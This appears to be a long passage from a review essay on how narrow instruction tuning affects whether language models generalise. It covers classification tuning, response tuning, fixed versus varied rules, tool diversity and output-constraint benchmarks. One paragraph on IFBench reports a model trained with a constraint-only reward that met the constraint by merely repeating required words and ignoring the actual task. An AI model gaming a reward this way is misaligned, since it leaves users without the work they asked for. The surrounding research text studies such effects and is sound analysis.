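Long training on classification can damage a model's ability to write. In *CLSGen*, Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model an extra layer that outputs a probability instead of a word, and trained the model only on classification. They regularly asked it for written answers in a set format. After the 11th pass through the data, a program could read almost none of its answers. By the 13th, it was writing strings of meaningless fragments, such as "Pom Pom Pom".

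This is much worse than answering "True" to everything, which at least requires producing a real word. Yoon and colleagues' training didn't reward the model for producing words, because the loss depended only on the new layer. The model's written answers agreed less and less with its classifications from the start of training, so the damage also began early. But only a recovery experiment could show how much of the ability was actually lost.

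### What to check when a score is low

Each kind of failure calls for a different check:

| Failure | Typical answer | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output format | "True" in reply to a request for a summary | Read the answers, then compare the probabilities of the permitted ones |
| Trained rule applied to a new question | A well-formed answer that fits the old question | Use inputs on which the old and new questions have different answers |
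| Loss of ability | Meaningless text, or wrong answers in the right format | Retrain briefly on related examples that do not contain the test answers |

A model's score can fall after tuning even if it had no skill to lose, as one of Wang and colleagues' results shows. They tuned mT5 on multiple-choice questions with the answers A to D, then gave it a True/False test about word meanings. Accuracy fell from 49.7% to zero. The base model had only been guessing, and a model that kept guessing "True" or "False" would still have scored about 50%, so the tuned model was probably answering with letters. After two-stage tuning on the same questions, mT5 scored 50%.

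Formatting failures and weaker problem-solving can also occur together. *Third Eye* (2026), a study of models trained repeatedly to improve themselves, tested them on school mathematics problems. With further training, the share of answers from which a program could not extract a number rose from 4.5% to 10.2% for Llama-3.2-3B, and from 4.7% to 15.1% for SmolLM3, another small model. The researchers note that these failures do not show how much of the overall decline came from formatting and how much from weaker problem-solving.

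In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), tuning on specialised tasks lowered scores for general abilities, including instruction following, by 33.2 percentage points on average. One of the tests, MathIF, requires a model to solve a mathematics problem while obeying a further instruction, such as writing only in lowercase. An answer fails if the solution is wrong or the instruction is broken, so scoring the two separately would show which ability the model had failed to use.

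## Narrow tuning that still produces general instruction following

After tuning on entailment labels, mT5 answered "True" to almost any request. Hewitt and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B on five datasets that were just as narrow but had longer responses. With four of the five, the tuned models gave reasonable answers to a wide range of requests.

### Five narrow training sets

Each dataset contained a single task:

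- 374 requests for short Python programs
- 1,000 school mathematics problems with worked solutions
- 571 poems, requested by title
- 1,000 recipes, requested by the name of the dish
- 1,000 chess games, where the prompt gives the players' ratings and the response lists the moves.

The test was AlpacaEval, a collection of varied user requests, most of them new to the narrowly tuned models in wording, meaning, task type and output format. The prompts contained no worked examples. For comparison, the researchers tuned the same base models on LIMA, a set of 1,030 varied requests with carefully chosen responses. Another language model picked the better of the two answers to each request, with a correction for its preference for longer answers. A win rate of 50% means the narrowly tuned model was as good as the broadly tuned one.

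| Tuning data | Llama-2-7B win rate (%) | OLMo-7B win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Python | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Mathematics | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poetry | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess | 2.1 | 6.3 |

The standard deviation over five training runs was never above 1.1 points, so chance does not explain the gains. Only the models tuned on chess performed about the same as before tuning.

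These win rates are still well below parity. A win rate of 23.7% could come from a model that matches its rival on about 47% of requests and always loses on the rest, or from one that answers nearly every request but a little worse. The average does not distinguish the two, though Hewitt and colleagues observe that models with win rates above about 10% already give reasonable responses.

They also chose the length of training in a way that favoured general ability. They tried between 5 and 20 passes through each dataset and kept the number that gave the best results on 56 general requests. Someone training a model only to write recipes would choose the number that gave the best recipes, and might get a model that generalises less well.

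### When the training style appears

The mathematics-tuned model used its training style mostly for mathematics. Hewitt and colleagues measured how similar each test request was to the training problems, and how similar each response was to the training solutions. Requests very close to the training problems got solutions in the same notation. Most others got ordinary answers, except for a final line with four hash signs and a number, carried over from the training data. Similarly, when asked about the names of US states, the recipe-tuned model answered in a list that began with a hyphen, as all its training recipes did.

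This is much milder than the format specialisation of models tuned on labels. Every request in the training data called for a mathematical solution, so the loss did not penalise the model for using the same style on other requests. The restriction of the style to mathematics must come from what the base model had already learned about which responses suit which requests.

### Tuning on responses alone

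Response tuning trains a model on responses without their instructions, so it tests more directly whether the base model already knows which response goes with which request. When Hewitt and colleagues applied it to LIMA, Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of comparisons with the version that had also seen the instructions, and OLMo-7B won 43.7%.

The researchers checked two ways the models might have received that information. About a tenth of LIMA's responses begin by restating the request, but rewriting those responses left OLMo-7B's win rate almost unchanged, at 43.3%. The prompts also labelled the two speakers "user" and "assistant", which might have signalled a conversation. With the neutral labels "A" and "B", Llama-2-7B still had a win rate of 41.8%.

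An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, ran a separate test with four newer models, three sets of responses and human raters. The raters accepted at most 6% of the untuned models' answers. They accepted 82% to 98% of answers from models tuned on responses alone, and 86% to 99% when training included the instructions.

Tuning can produce instruction following even when the training responses aren't answers. An and colleagues took 1,000 passages from news articles, had GPT-4o rewrite them in a friendly tone, and tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the results. The tuned model explained how bees make honey and how to cook an omelette. GPT-4 rated its answers 3.24 on average, compared with 2.12 for the untuned model and 3.70 after response tuning on LIMA.

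Another experiment shows that response-tuned models' outputs do depend on the request. An and colleagues added 500 refusals to 1,000 LIMA responses, without the harmful requests that had prompted them. After response tuning, Gemma-2-9B refused 72% of harmful requests, up from 24% without the added refusals. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 14% to 20%. The added refusals included reasons for declining, which indicated the kinds of request they suited, but the tuning data had no examples pairing them with those requests.

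Training on instructions still helps a model follow the details of a request. On a test that breaks each request into separate requirements, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of them, the response-tuned version met 69%, and the untuned model met 36%. In one example, the response-tuned model was asked to put semicolon-separated keywords in brackets after each exam question, but it put them before the question and separated them with commas.

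### Preferring the right response without writing it

If base models can already match responses to requests, their failure to answer needs an explanation. Hewitt and colleagues propose that a base model prefers the right response to other responses, but considers some text that is not a response at all more probable than either. To test this, they paired requests at random and checked how often

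$$p(\text{its own response} \mid \text{request}) > p(\text{the other request's response} \mid \text{request}).$$

A model that ignored the request would get this right about half the time. The Llama-2-7B base model got it right 80.4% of the time, and the LIMA-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%, so tuning on varied instructions did not improve this ability in either model.

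However, the test is easy. The other response is usually about a different subject, so a model could do well just by matching words, such as "tiramisu" in both the request and the recipe. Choosing between a recipe for tiramisu and a history of tiramisu would be harder. The comparison also uses the probability of the whole response, which tends to be lower for longer responses, so some of the errors may only reflect length. The results show that base models connect requests with relevant text, but not that they can carry out those requests.

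### Three hand-written rules

Hewitt and colleagues also got a base model to answer requests without training it. They wrote three rules that give every possible next word *w* a score *r*(*w*), and used the scores to adjust the base model's probabilities:

$$p(w) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w)\, e^{r(w)}$$

One rule makes the response increasingly likely to end as it gets longer. After 100 tokens, it adds 6 to the score for ending, which multiplies the odds of stopping by about 400. Another rule changes the scores of 15 words and symbols by fixed amounts. For example, it subtracts 5 from the score for "I", because the base model often began needless refusals with that word, and it slightly raises the scores of symbols used in lists and headings. The last rule subtracts 1.5 from the scores of words that the model has already used, which cuts their odds to about a fifth.

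With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons against its LIMA-tuned version, slightly more than after tuning on mathematics. Removing any of the three rules lowered the win rate, to 10.4% without the rule about ending, 14.3% without the penalty for repetition and 16.3% without the fixed changes.

None of the rules connects a kind of request with a kind of response, so that connection must come from the base model. But the researchers adjusted the rules by hand until they worked on the 56 general requests. In the published code, the penalty for repetition also covers words in the request, which discourages the model from copying or rephrasing it. Much of what the rules do is stop the base model from rambling, repeating itself and refusing. Narrow tuning on well-formed responses could easily have the same effect, whatever the responses are about.

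### The elicitation argument

These experiments support the elicitation account. *LIMA* (2023) proposed the best-known version of it, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that later tuning teaches it which formats to use with people. The main evidence was that tuning on about 1,000 examples made a strong model follow instructions well. Those examples were varied, since they came from question-and-answer sites, how-to guides and the researchers' own writing. *LIMA* therefore shows that a tuning set can be small, and the experiments with poems and mathematics show that it can also be narrow, at some cost in quality.

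Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to make the hypothesis measurable. They ask for the length of the shortest program *P* that reaches a score δ on a task *T* when it can use a model with weights θ:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

A task is superficial for a model, in this sense, if a short program gives a high score. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, all of which count towards its length. A program of 4,358 bits, about as long as a short paragraph, raised the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on school mathematics to 72.2%. None of the base models tested scored above 29.6% unaided. On IFEval, which tests checkable requirements such as avoiding commas, the seven-billion-parameter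 Olmo 3 needed a program of about three megabytes to reach its best score of 68.5%.

Three megabytes is far less than the terabytes of text used in pretraining, but far more than three hand-written rules. The task may need less than three megabytes, since there could be a shorter program that nobody has found. Still, the gap between three megabytes and three rules suggests that answering in a generally helpful way takes much less adjustment than meeting exact requirements. An and colleagues' result on separate requirements also suggests this.

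Critics of the hypothesis have pointed out that performance often keeps improving well beyond a thousand examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond that the necessary length depends on the desired score, and they do not set a length or score at which tuning stops being superficial. This makes the hypothesis clearer but harder to refute, because it becomes a matter of degree.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also challenges *LIMA*'s claim. It allowed changes only to a model's output layer. These changes were enough to make a base model's answers safe, but the model still trailed the fully tuned one on mathematics and truthfulness. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to limit superficial changes to one layer. They also found that this method needed long programs and gave low accuracy.

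Laubrock found a clear case of training bringing out an ability the base model already had, though with full post-training rather than narrow tuning. Probes could detect from the internal states of every base model whether a negated statement was true, but several of these models gave answers that did not reflect it. Post-training corrected the answers. The weights responsible were in the middle layers, while for judgements of who wrote a text they were in the early layers. Bringing out an existing ability can therefore require changes well before a model's final layers.

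### What the chat scores leave out

AlpacaEval rewards helpful answers to open-ended requests, and base models are trained on much text that resembles such answers. It is a weaker test of whether a model follows an instruction when the input suggests a different response. For example, a model could answer a request for a cake recipe by responding only to the words "cake" and "recipe". The results are therefore stronger evidence that narrow tuning elicits relevant, well-formed answers than that it elicits exact instruction following.

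The base models' very low scores may also exaggerate how much tuning changes them. The prompts in these experiments marked the user's and the assistant's turns with special markers that are rare in ordinary text. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared models with 1.8 billion parameters, trained from scratch in different ways. A model trained only on ordinary web documents, and prompted with the plain words "Instruction:" and "Answer:", won about 36% of AlpacaEval comparisons with a model trained entirely on instructions and answers. The instruction-trained model was small and not a strong baseline, but the untuned base model could clearly produce usable answers.

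### Instruction data in pretraining

The elicitation argument is less surprising if base models have already had some form of instruction tuning. In 2024, Hewitt and colleagues described this practice as increasingly common, so they included OLMo-7B as a cleaner case. An and colleagues repeated their main test on the same model, and response tuning won 37% of comparisons with instruction tuning.

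Later models from the same family are a less clean test because they saw instruction data before any tuning for chat. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the developers of OLMo 2 added FLAN's instruction data in a middle stage of training, after the main pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports doing the same for its successor, along with adding examples from a general tuning set, to prepare the model for instruction tuning. A mixture with instruction data and written-out reasoning beat one without them on every group of base-model tests, raising the average from 48.8 to 50.7. This comparison does not separate the effect of the instructions from that of the reasoning.

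Instructions alone can have a large effect. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), adding 7% instruction data near the end of pretraining, with no other changes, raised a small model's MMLU score by about seven points.

Patel and colleagues go furthest, replacing ordinary pretraining text altogether. They used 4.3 million templates to turn web documents into about 1.08 billion instructions with answers, and trained models on nothing else. On a mixture of knowledge tests, their model scored 33.0%, compared with 24.0% for one trained on the original documents. They demonstrate a method but do not measure how many developers use such data, which is hard to establish because developers do not publish the training text for most models.

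If a model like this were tuned on poems and could still answer other requests, that would show only that the poems had not undone its earlier training. It would be weak evidence about whether a narrow set of instructions can teach general instruction following, or whether ordinary text is enough to produce it.

An and colleagues argue that their base models had probably not been trained on much instruction data in the chat format, because the models almost never gave acceptable answers before tuning. But instruction data can use other formats. The developers of Olmo 3, for example, removed the special markers and separated requests from responses with blank lines. A base model could have been trained on millions of instructions in this form and still fail when a prompt contains the markers.

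Models trained only on old text avoid most of this problem. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained only on text from before 1931. In a post of the same name, Willison (2026) gives its size as 13 billion parameters and notes that the chat version was tuned on instructions and responses drawn from reference works of the same period. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) includes a LIMA-tuned version of a model with an even earlier cutoff. Both models' tuning data cover many subjects, so they do not test narrow tuning. Tuning one of these base models only on old poems, then asking it for a recipe, would be a much better test of what ordinary text can teach.

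### Do uniform outputs cause the failures?

Tuning on chess or True/False data fails to produce general instruction following. The outputs in both datasets are very uniform, while poems and mathematical solutions vary much more. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chess tuning failed partly because nearly every game starts with one of a few moves.

Such uniformity could cause failure. If most training responses begin with "1. e4", the model can lower its loss by making that opening more probable after any request. Once it has written the opening, the most natural continuation is the rest of a chess game. Mathematical solutions don't all share an opening and often begin with a name or quantity from the problem, so the model has to keep using the prompt to predict them.

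Another possible cause is that the chess prompts contain almost no useful information. Two players' ratings do not reveal their moves, so a model could learn to ignore the prompt. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, because response tuning works well even though its prompts contain no information at all. The comparison is imperfect, since response tuning gives the model no instructions that it could learn to ignore.

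Two other results are hard to reconcile with the uniform-output hypothesis. All the training recipes began with a hyphen, yet the recipe-tuned models could answer other requests. Perhaps this is because a hyphen can introduce almost any list, unlike "1. e4", which can introduce only a chess game. The result for French translations is harder to explain, because they vary as much as poems do, yet tuning mT5 on them eliminated nearly all of its score on trivia questions. The hypothesis can explain this only if a shared language also counts as uniformity, or if mT5 is more easily disrupted than Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B.

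The datasets differ in other ways too. Many of the poems are famous, so the base models may have already memorised them, in which case training would have changed the models less. Chess notation and one-word labels also look less like ordinary prose than poems do. The hypothesis fits most of the evidence but remains untested, because there are few cases and they differ in many ways.

An experiment could test whether uniform responses cause the failure to generalise by holding the task fixed and changing only the form of the responses. Researchers could train three copies of one base model to judge whether proposed answers to mathematics problems are right. The first copy would train on the responses "True" and "False", and the second on the same verdicts inside varied explanations. The third would train on long responses that are identical except for the verdict, to separate the effect of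 uniformity from that of length. Once all three judged the answers equally well, researchers would test them on general requests. If uniformity is the cause, only the second copy should follow those requests.

An even simpler check with chess would be to start each training game from a different position. This would remove the common openings but keep the notation and the uninformative prompts. If the model still answered every request with chess moves, uniform openings could not be the main cause.

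### Why models trained from scratch need more instructions

Small transformers trained from scratch needed hundreds of rewriting rules before they could apply a new one, whereas Llama-2-7B began answering questions about geography after being tuned only on poems. The main difference is what the models can do before this training starts. A randomly initialised transformer cannot find a pattern in a string or copy text from its prompt, so it has to learn these operations from the rules.

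A pretrained model can already continue a request, repeat it or answer it, among other things. Tuning only has to make answering the most likely of these behaviours. In principle, picking one of 1,000 existing behaviours takes only about 10 bits of information, far less than specifying a new one. Almost any set of sensible responses could supply those bits, as long as it does not also teach the model to give the same response to everything.

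Vergara-Browne and colleagues compare tuning from random weights with tuning from pretrained weights, using the same tasks and tuning methods. With the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3, their best results from random weights were 1.1% on school mathematics and 26.6% on IFEval, compared with 67.6% and 68.5% from pretrained weights. The 26.6% probably overstates what the random model learned, since even nonsense can satisfy a requirement to avoid commas. They took the pretrained weights from before the stage in which the developers deliberately added instruction data, so that data is unlikely to explain the difference. But the tuning examples had the same kinds of requirement as the test, so the comparison shows how much pretraining helps a model learn a task, not how far narrow tuning generalises.

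Elicitation also seems to work better with more pretraining. In An and colleagues' tests, raters accepted 90% of the answers from response-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, which was pretrained on eight trillion tokens, and 84% from Gemma-2-2B, which was pretrained on two trillion. The larger model also had a slightly higher win rate against its instruction-tuned counterpart, at 40.0% compared with 37.6%. The models differ in both size and amount of training data, so either could explain the difference.

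A pretrained model still needs varied training to learn an operation that is new to it. Llama-2-7B could answer general questions after tuning on poems alone, but it needed training on many rules to learn Zhang and colleagues' encryption task.

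## Training with a fixed instruction and with a varied one

A model tuned on poems and one tuned on chess games differ in their texts and answers as well as their instructions. A cleaner test keeps the task the same and changes a single rule in the prompt. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) reports two such tests, and in both, further tuning on correct answers made the model much worse at following a changed rule.

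### A card game with a changed rule

In the card game, the model got four playing cards and had to write a formula that used each card's number once and equalled 24. The prompt always gave the value of the face cards. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The other task was to navigate city streets from written directions. In training, the model chose its turns from compass directions such as "north", and in the test it chose from relative directions such as "left".

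Chu and colleagues first tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on correct responses, then continued from that point in two ways. One copy had more supervised tuning, which trains a model on given responses, as instruction tuning does. The other had reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Both copies trained on one rule only. These are their scores under the changed rule, in per cent, on the text-only versions of the tasks:

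| Task | Starting point | More supervised tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game (hands solved) | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Navigation (correct steps) | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |

The navigation result is easier to interpret than the card result. The directions in the published examples give each turn in both forms, as in "turn left to face east", so the model mostly had to pick out a different word. The card test changed the numbers as well as the rule, because every test hand contained a face card and the model had to calculate with card values above 10, which never came up in training.

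Chu and colleagues concluded that the memorisation comes from supervised tuning itself, not from the data. They based this on another run of the card game, in which the training examples also included wrong attempts and feedback on them. Supervised tuning failed there too. But the face cards kept the same value throughout training, so using the rule still would not have improved the model's performance on the training examples.

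### Keeping the skill but ignoring the rule

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, suspected that the unchanging rule caused the failure. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training data consisted of 10,000 card examples and 3,981 Sokoban positions, each position paired with a good move found by a search program. In training, the Sokoban prompts always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the card prompts always gave face cards the value 10.

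The tests used the same puzzles but changed the names of the moves or the values of the cards. Moves became numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols, such as "*" for up and "M" for right, and face cards counted as 5 or 7. During training, success on these variants typically rose briefly and then fell to near zero, while success under the trained rule stayed high.

To find out why, Lin and colleagues measured how often a response was valid, meaning it used the move names or card values given in the prompt, whether or not it solved the puzzle. Validity started high and dropped quickly during tuning. The models could therefore follow the new rules before tuning, but followed them less often as they learned the game.

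The most informative test used a "fake" environment, in which the prompt gives the new names but the scoring program accepts only the old ones. A model will fail this test if it can no longer play or if it uses the new names, so success shows that it plays well and ignores the new names.

In Sokoban, the tuned Qwen model solved 93% of puzzles in the fake environment and 98% under the trained rule, while the tuned Llama model solved 90% and 92%. In the card game, the tuned Llama model solved 68% and 71%. None of the three tuned models solved any of the real variants, so they had kept the skill but stopped using the rule in the prompt.

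Qwen was an exception in the card game. It solved 61% of the hands under the trained rule, about a quarter when face cards were worth 5 or 7, and only 1% in the fake environment. It was evidently not still counting face cards as 10, so something else must explain the drop when their values changed.

### Changing the rule from one example to the next

Lin and colleagues then varied the rule during training. Each Sokoban example named the four moves with randomly chosen words, which the prompt defined. The card examples used several values for face cards, such as 8 for all of them, or 7, 8 and 9 for the jack, queen and king. The same puzzle could now have different correct answers, so the model had to read the rule. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved by models trained on answers without written-out reasoning.

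| Test | Qwen, fixed rule | Qwen, varied rule | Llama, fixed rule | Llama, varied rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, usual names | 98 | 91 | 92 | 91 |
| Letters as names | 0 | 92 | 0 | 89 |
| Numbers as names | 0 | 89 | 0 | 91 |
| Arbitrary symbols as names | 0 | 84 | 0 | 85 |
| Sokoban, fake environment | 93 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Cards, face cards worth 10 | 61 | 78 | 71 | 82 |
| Face cards worth 5 | 23 | 71 | 0 | 64 |
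| Face cards worth 7 | 25 | 70 | 0 | 72 |

The models had trained with words as names, but they could also use letters, numbers and symbols, which is hard to explain if they were just looking up memorised names. The figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the point in each training run with the best average over the tests they report, including the harder puzzles but not the fake environment. However, that choice could not account for the difference between 0% and 84%.

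Lin and colleagues had less success when they kept the rule fixed but penalised the model for moving its weights away from their starting values. With the strongest penalty, Llama solved 48% to 67% of the renamed Sokoban puzzles, but its success with the usual names fell from 92% to 77%. In the card game, even the weakest penalty cut success under the trained rule from 71% to 56%, while success under the new rules rose only to 17% and 25%. They also tried penalising changes in the model's output probabilities, but those results are less trustworthy because two of the published Sokoban rows are identical for Qwen and Llama.

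### Harder puzzles

Varying the rule did not help with harder puzzles. On a larger Sokoban grid, Qwen's success rate was 64% with fixed names and 53% with varied ones. With two boxes, the rates were 35% and 33% on the original grid, and 19% and 9% on the larger one. Llama's results were similarly poor. In the card game, neither model solved more than 4% of hands that included a number from 14 to 19, or more than 1% of hands with five cards.

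Varied prompts did not resolve the failure on Chu and colleagues' card test with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13. Qwen's score rose from 6% to 7% and Llama's from 0% to 6%. Lin and colleagues nevertheless write that varied prompts resolve the failures that Chu and colleagues reported. The test requires the model to read the new rule and to calculate with larger numbers, and training on varied rules gave practice only in reading the rule.

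Training on written-out reasoning helped much more on the harder cases. It raised both models to 86% on that card test even with a fixed rule, and to 89% with a varied one. When face cards were worth 5, Qwen scored 90% and Llama 91% after training on reasoning with a fixed rule. A model trained on a fixed instruction can therefore sometimes follow a new one.

In Sokoban, however, models trained on reasoning with fixed names solved only 22% and 21% of puzzles with arbitrary symbols, while those trained with varied names solved 100% and 99%. Lin and colleagues do not establish why reasoning was enough for the cards but not for Sokoban. Qwen3-8B generated the reasoning after reinforcement learning on each game, and wrong answers were filtered out. Some of the success of supervised tuning here may therefore come from that reinforcement learning.

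### Paraphrases and changes of meaning

FLAN's finding that extra templates hardly helped does not necessarily contradict the benefit of varied rules, because most of those templates were paraphrases, which leave the correct answer unchanged. A model trained on twenty wordings of "a king counts as 10" could still learn to count every king as 10. The random move names in Sokoban, by contrast, change the correct answer.

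If this is right, a model tuned on one fixed instruction should still work when the instruction is paraphrased but fail when its meaning changes. Martin and Roger's classifiers fit this pattern. Rewording the trained question did not change their performance, but they sometimes kept applying the trained rule when given a new question.

Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, tested the effect of paraphrases in more detail. Choi took Qwen3 models of three sizes, all of which had already had general instruction tuning, and tuned them further to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Each tuning run used one fixed instruction, and Choi then tested the models on ten paraphrases absent from tuning. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how well a model ranks relevant passages near the top, and "spread" is the standard deviation of the score across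 the ten paraphrases. The tuned figures are for the shorter of the two main training instructions.

| Model size (parameters) | Mean score before | Mean score after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.375 | 0.524 | 0.091 | 0.027 |
| 4 billion | 0.638 | 0.724 | 0.033 | 0.014 |
| 8 billion | 0.710 | 0.741 | 0.013 | 0.009 |

Tuning on one wording made the two smaller models much less sensitive to wording, reducing the spread by 54% to 71% across both training instructions. The largest model was not very sensitive to begin with, and its change was within the range of chance. Its spread rose from 0.013 to 0.019 with a longer training instruction that defined relevance in detail, but this rise, taken alone, was also within the range of chance. Choi found a statistically reliable difference between the two training instructions for this model, but not for Mistral-7B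 or Gemma-2-9B.

A model can have a small spread without understanding paraphrases. One that ignored the instruction and always judged relevance would have a spread of zero. All ten paraphrases call for the same judgement, so this test cannot distinguish such a model from one that understands them. Distinguishing them would require an eleventh instruction with a different meaning, such as to judge whether the passage contradicts the query.

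Measured sensitivity to wording also depends on the scoring method. In a second task, on product searches, Choi's tuned models became more sensitive to wording when they wrote their answers freely. This increase disappeared when Choi compared the probabilities of the two labels instead, even though over 99% of the written answers were valid labels.

### Tools

The same question arises for models that act as agents, calling tools such as a web search or a medical database. Developers often train them on one kind of task with a fixed set of tools. *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of extending such training for Qwen3-8B. One added more web-research tasks that used only a search tool and a browsing tool. The other kept the number of examples at 12,000 and widened the range of tools, from 174 mostly financial ones to 373 that also covered medicine, biology and academic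 research. To make sure each task was solvable, a model first ran the tools and then wrote a question that the results could answer.

The last column below is the plain average of the ten published test scores.

| Tuning data | Medical records | Software repair | Web research (GAIA) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4 | 10.8 | 22.4 | 14.2 |
| 12,000 web-research tasks | 22.9 | 4.4 | 38.1 | 21.5 |
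| 48,000 web-research tasks | 29.7 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 22.7 |
| 12,000 tasks, finance | 38.8 | 10.9 | 32.0 | 21.9 |
| 12,000 tasks, four fields | 47.6 | 12.5 | 50.5 | 29.9 |

A model trained on the widest range of tools scored higher on average than one trained on 48,000 web-research tasks, despite using a quarter of the data. It was slightly better even at web research. Training only on web research also made the model worse at handling medical records and repairing software than it had been before tuning, and adding more web-research data did not reverse this.

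Part of the advantage probably comes from similarity between the training and test tasks. The medical score rose from 38.8 to 43.6 when Chen and colleagues added medical tools. None of the four fields corresponded to software repair, and on that test the model trained on the widest set beat the untuned model by only 1.7 points. The researchers also modelled their training tasks on questions from existing benchmarks, including GAIA, so GAIA's style of question was not entirely new to the trained model. They did not use the medical or software tests in this way.

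New kinds of tool helped more than new combinations of familiar ones. Chen and colleagues expanded the finance data to 48,000 examples and gave each task its own selection from the same 174 tools. This raised the average from 21.9 to 27.0. When they instead spread the same number of examples over all four fields, the average reached 31.8.

### Output constraints

Many requests combine a task with a constraint on the answer, such as a maximum number of sentences. IFEval tests 25 kinds of constraint, and by 2025 many models scored above 80% on it. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which tests 58 new constraints. Tülu 3, a tuned model with eight billion parameters, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute such gaps to overfitting on the familiar constraints. But they also chose the new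 constraints to be challenging, so some of the gap must reflect difficulty.

They then trained an earlier version of Tülu 3 by reinforcement learning, with a program checking whether each constraint was met. The training prompts drew on IFEval's 25 constraints and 29 others, none of which appear in IFBench. The model's IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6. Prompts with several constraints at once worked better than prompts with one, and training on up to five or six helped even though the test prompts have at most three.

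The range of numbers in a constraint mattered too. When the model was trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20, it did worse than when the ranges matched. Training on a wider range that included the test range worked as well as training on a matching one, and often better. Leaving all length or keyword constraints out of training hurt the IFEval score most, while leaving out constraints on capital letters or format made almost no difference.

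This training had a side effect resembling the Sokoban failure in reverse. The reward depended only on the constraint, so training gave the model no incentive to do the rest of the task. Its score on AlpacaEval, which tests general helpfulness, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one published example, the model was asked for the most profitable price of a flower and told to include certain words, and it only repeated those words. Adding a reward for general quality raised the AlpacaEval score to 31.6 but lowered the IFBench score to 30, which erased most of the improvement on IFBench.

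### Reinforcement learning and the need for variety

Reinforcement learning can reduce the effect of a fixed instruction, but variety is still necessary. In Chu and colleagues' experiments, it improved performance under a changed rule even though training included only one rule. A likely reason is that it trains on the model's own responses. If the model already uses the rule in the instruction, many of the correct responses that training reinforces will come from using it. Lin and colleagues cite studies in which reinforcement learning kept models closer to their starting point than supervised tuning did. Their own penalty on changes to the weights also preserved some of the ability to follow new rules.

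Practice at correcting mistakes seems to account for part of reinforcement learning's advantage. Chu and colleagues let the model revise its answer after feedback, both in reinforcement learning and in the test, while the supervised examples in the main comparison contained single correct answers. Reinforcement learning improved the card score under the changed rule by 5.99 points when they allowed ten attempts, but by only 0.48 when they allowed one. It also failed to repair a navigation model that had already overfitted and got under 1% of steps right with the new directions.

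In Lin and colleagues' tests, models trained by reinforcement learning with a fixed rule solved fewer Sokoban puzzles when the names changed. Qwen solved 90% with the usual names and 55% to 76% with new ones, while Llama's rate fell from 43% to between 10% and 28%. These models began with a little tuning on written-out reasoning, so the fairest comparison is with models given supervised tuning on reasoning. In the card game, when face cards were worth 5 or 7, supervised models tuned on reasoning with a fixed rule solved 90% to 93% of hands, compared with 80% to 87% after reinforcement learning. The researchers did not try reinforcement learning with varied rules, which would have directly measured how much variety adds to it.

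A language model trained by reinforcement learning on a single prompt can perform worse when only the prompt's layout changes. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) trained small models to carry out simulated household tasks. Two T5 models succeeded more than 90% of the time with the training prompt, but less often when the prompt gave the same information in another order, inside tags or in ordinary prose. The models could choose only from a list of permitted actions, so invalid answers did not cause the drop. The drop was significantly smaller when training included an extra term that made the model represent the different layouts alike.

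These models were older and much smaller than Choi's, which may be why they handled rewording less well. The result does show that training on paraphrases can help a model recognise a familiar task in unfamiliar wording, which may explain T0's gains from extra templates.

Pyatkin and colleagues used the same prompts to compare reinforcement learning with DPO, which trains a model to prefer a response that meets every constraint over one that does not. Reinforcement learning scored 9 to 10 points higher on IFEval, whose constraints were familiar from training, but only 1.3 to 3.4 points higher on the unfamiliar constraints of IFBench, a difference of about four to ten of the 300 prompts.

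Chen and colleagues report that reinforcement learning amplifies the benefit of diverse tools. Reinforcement learning added 4.6 points to the average after supervised tuning on one field, 3.5 after tuning on two and 5.6 after tuning on four. The gain therefore did not increase steadily, and the amount of data grew with the number of fields. Models trained on one field averaged 25.9 after reinforcement learning, below the 29.1 that supervised tuning alone reached with four fields and four times as many examples.

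## Tests of whether tuned models read their instructions

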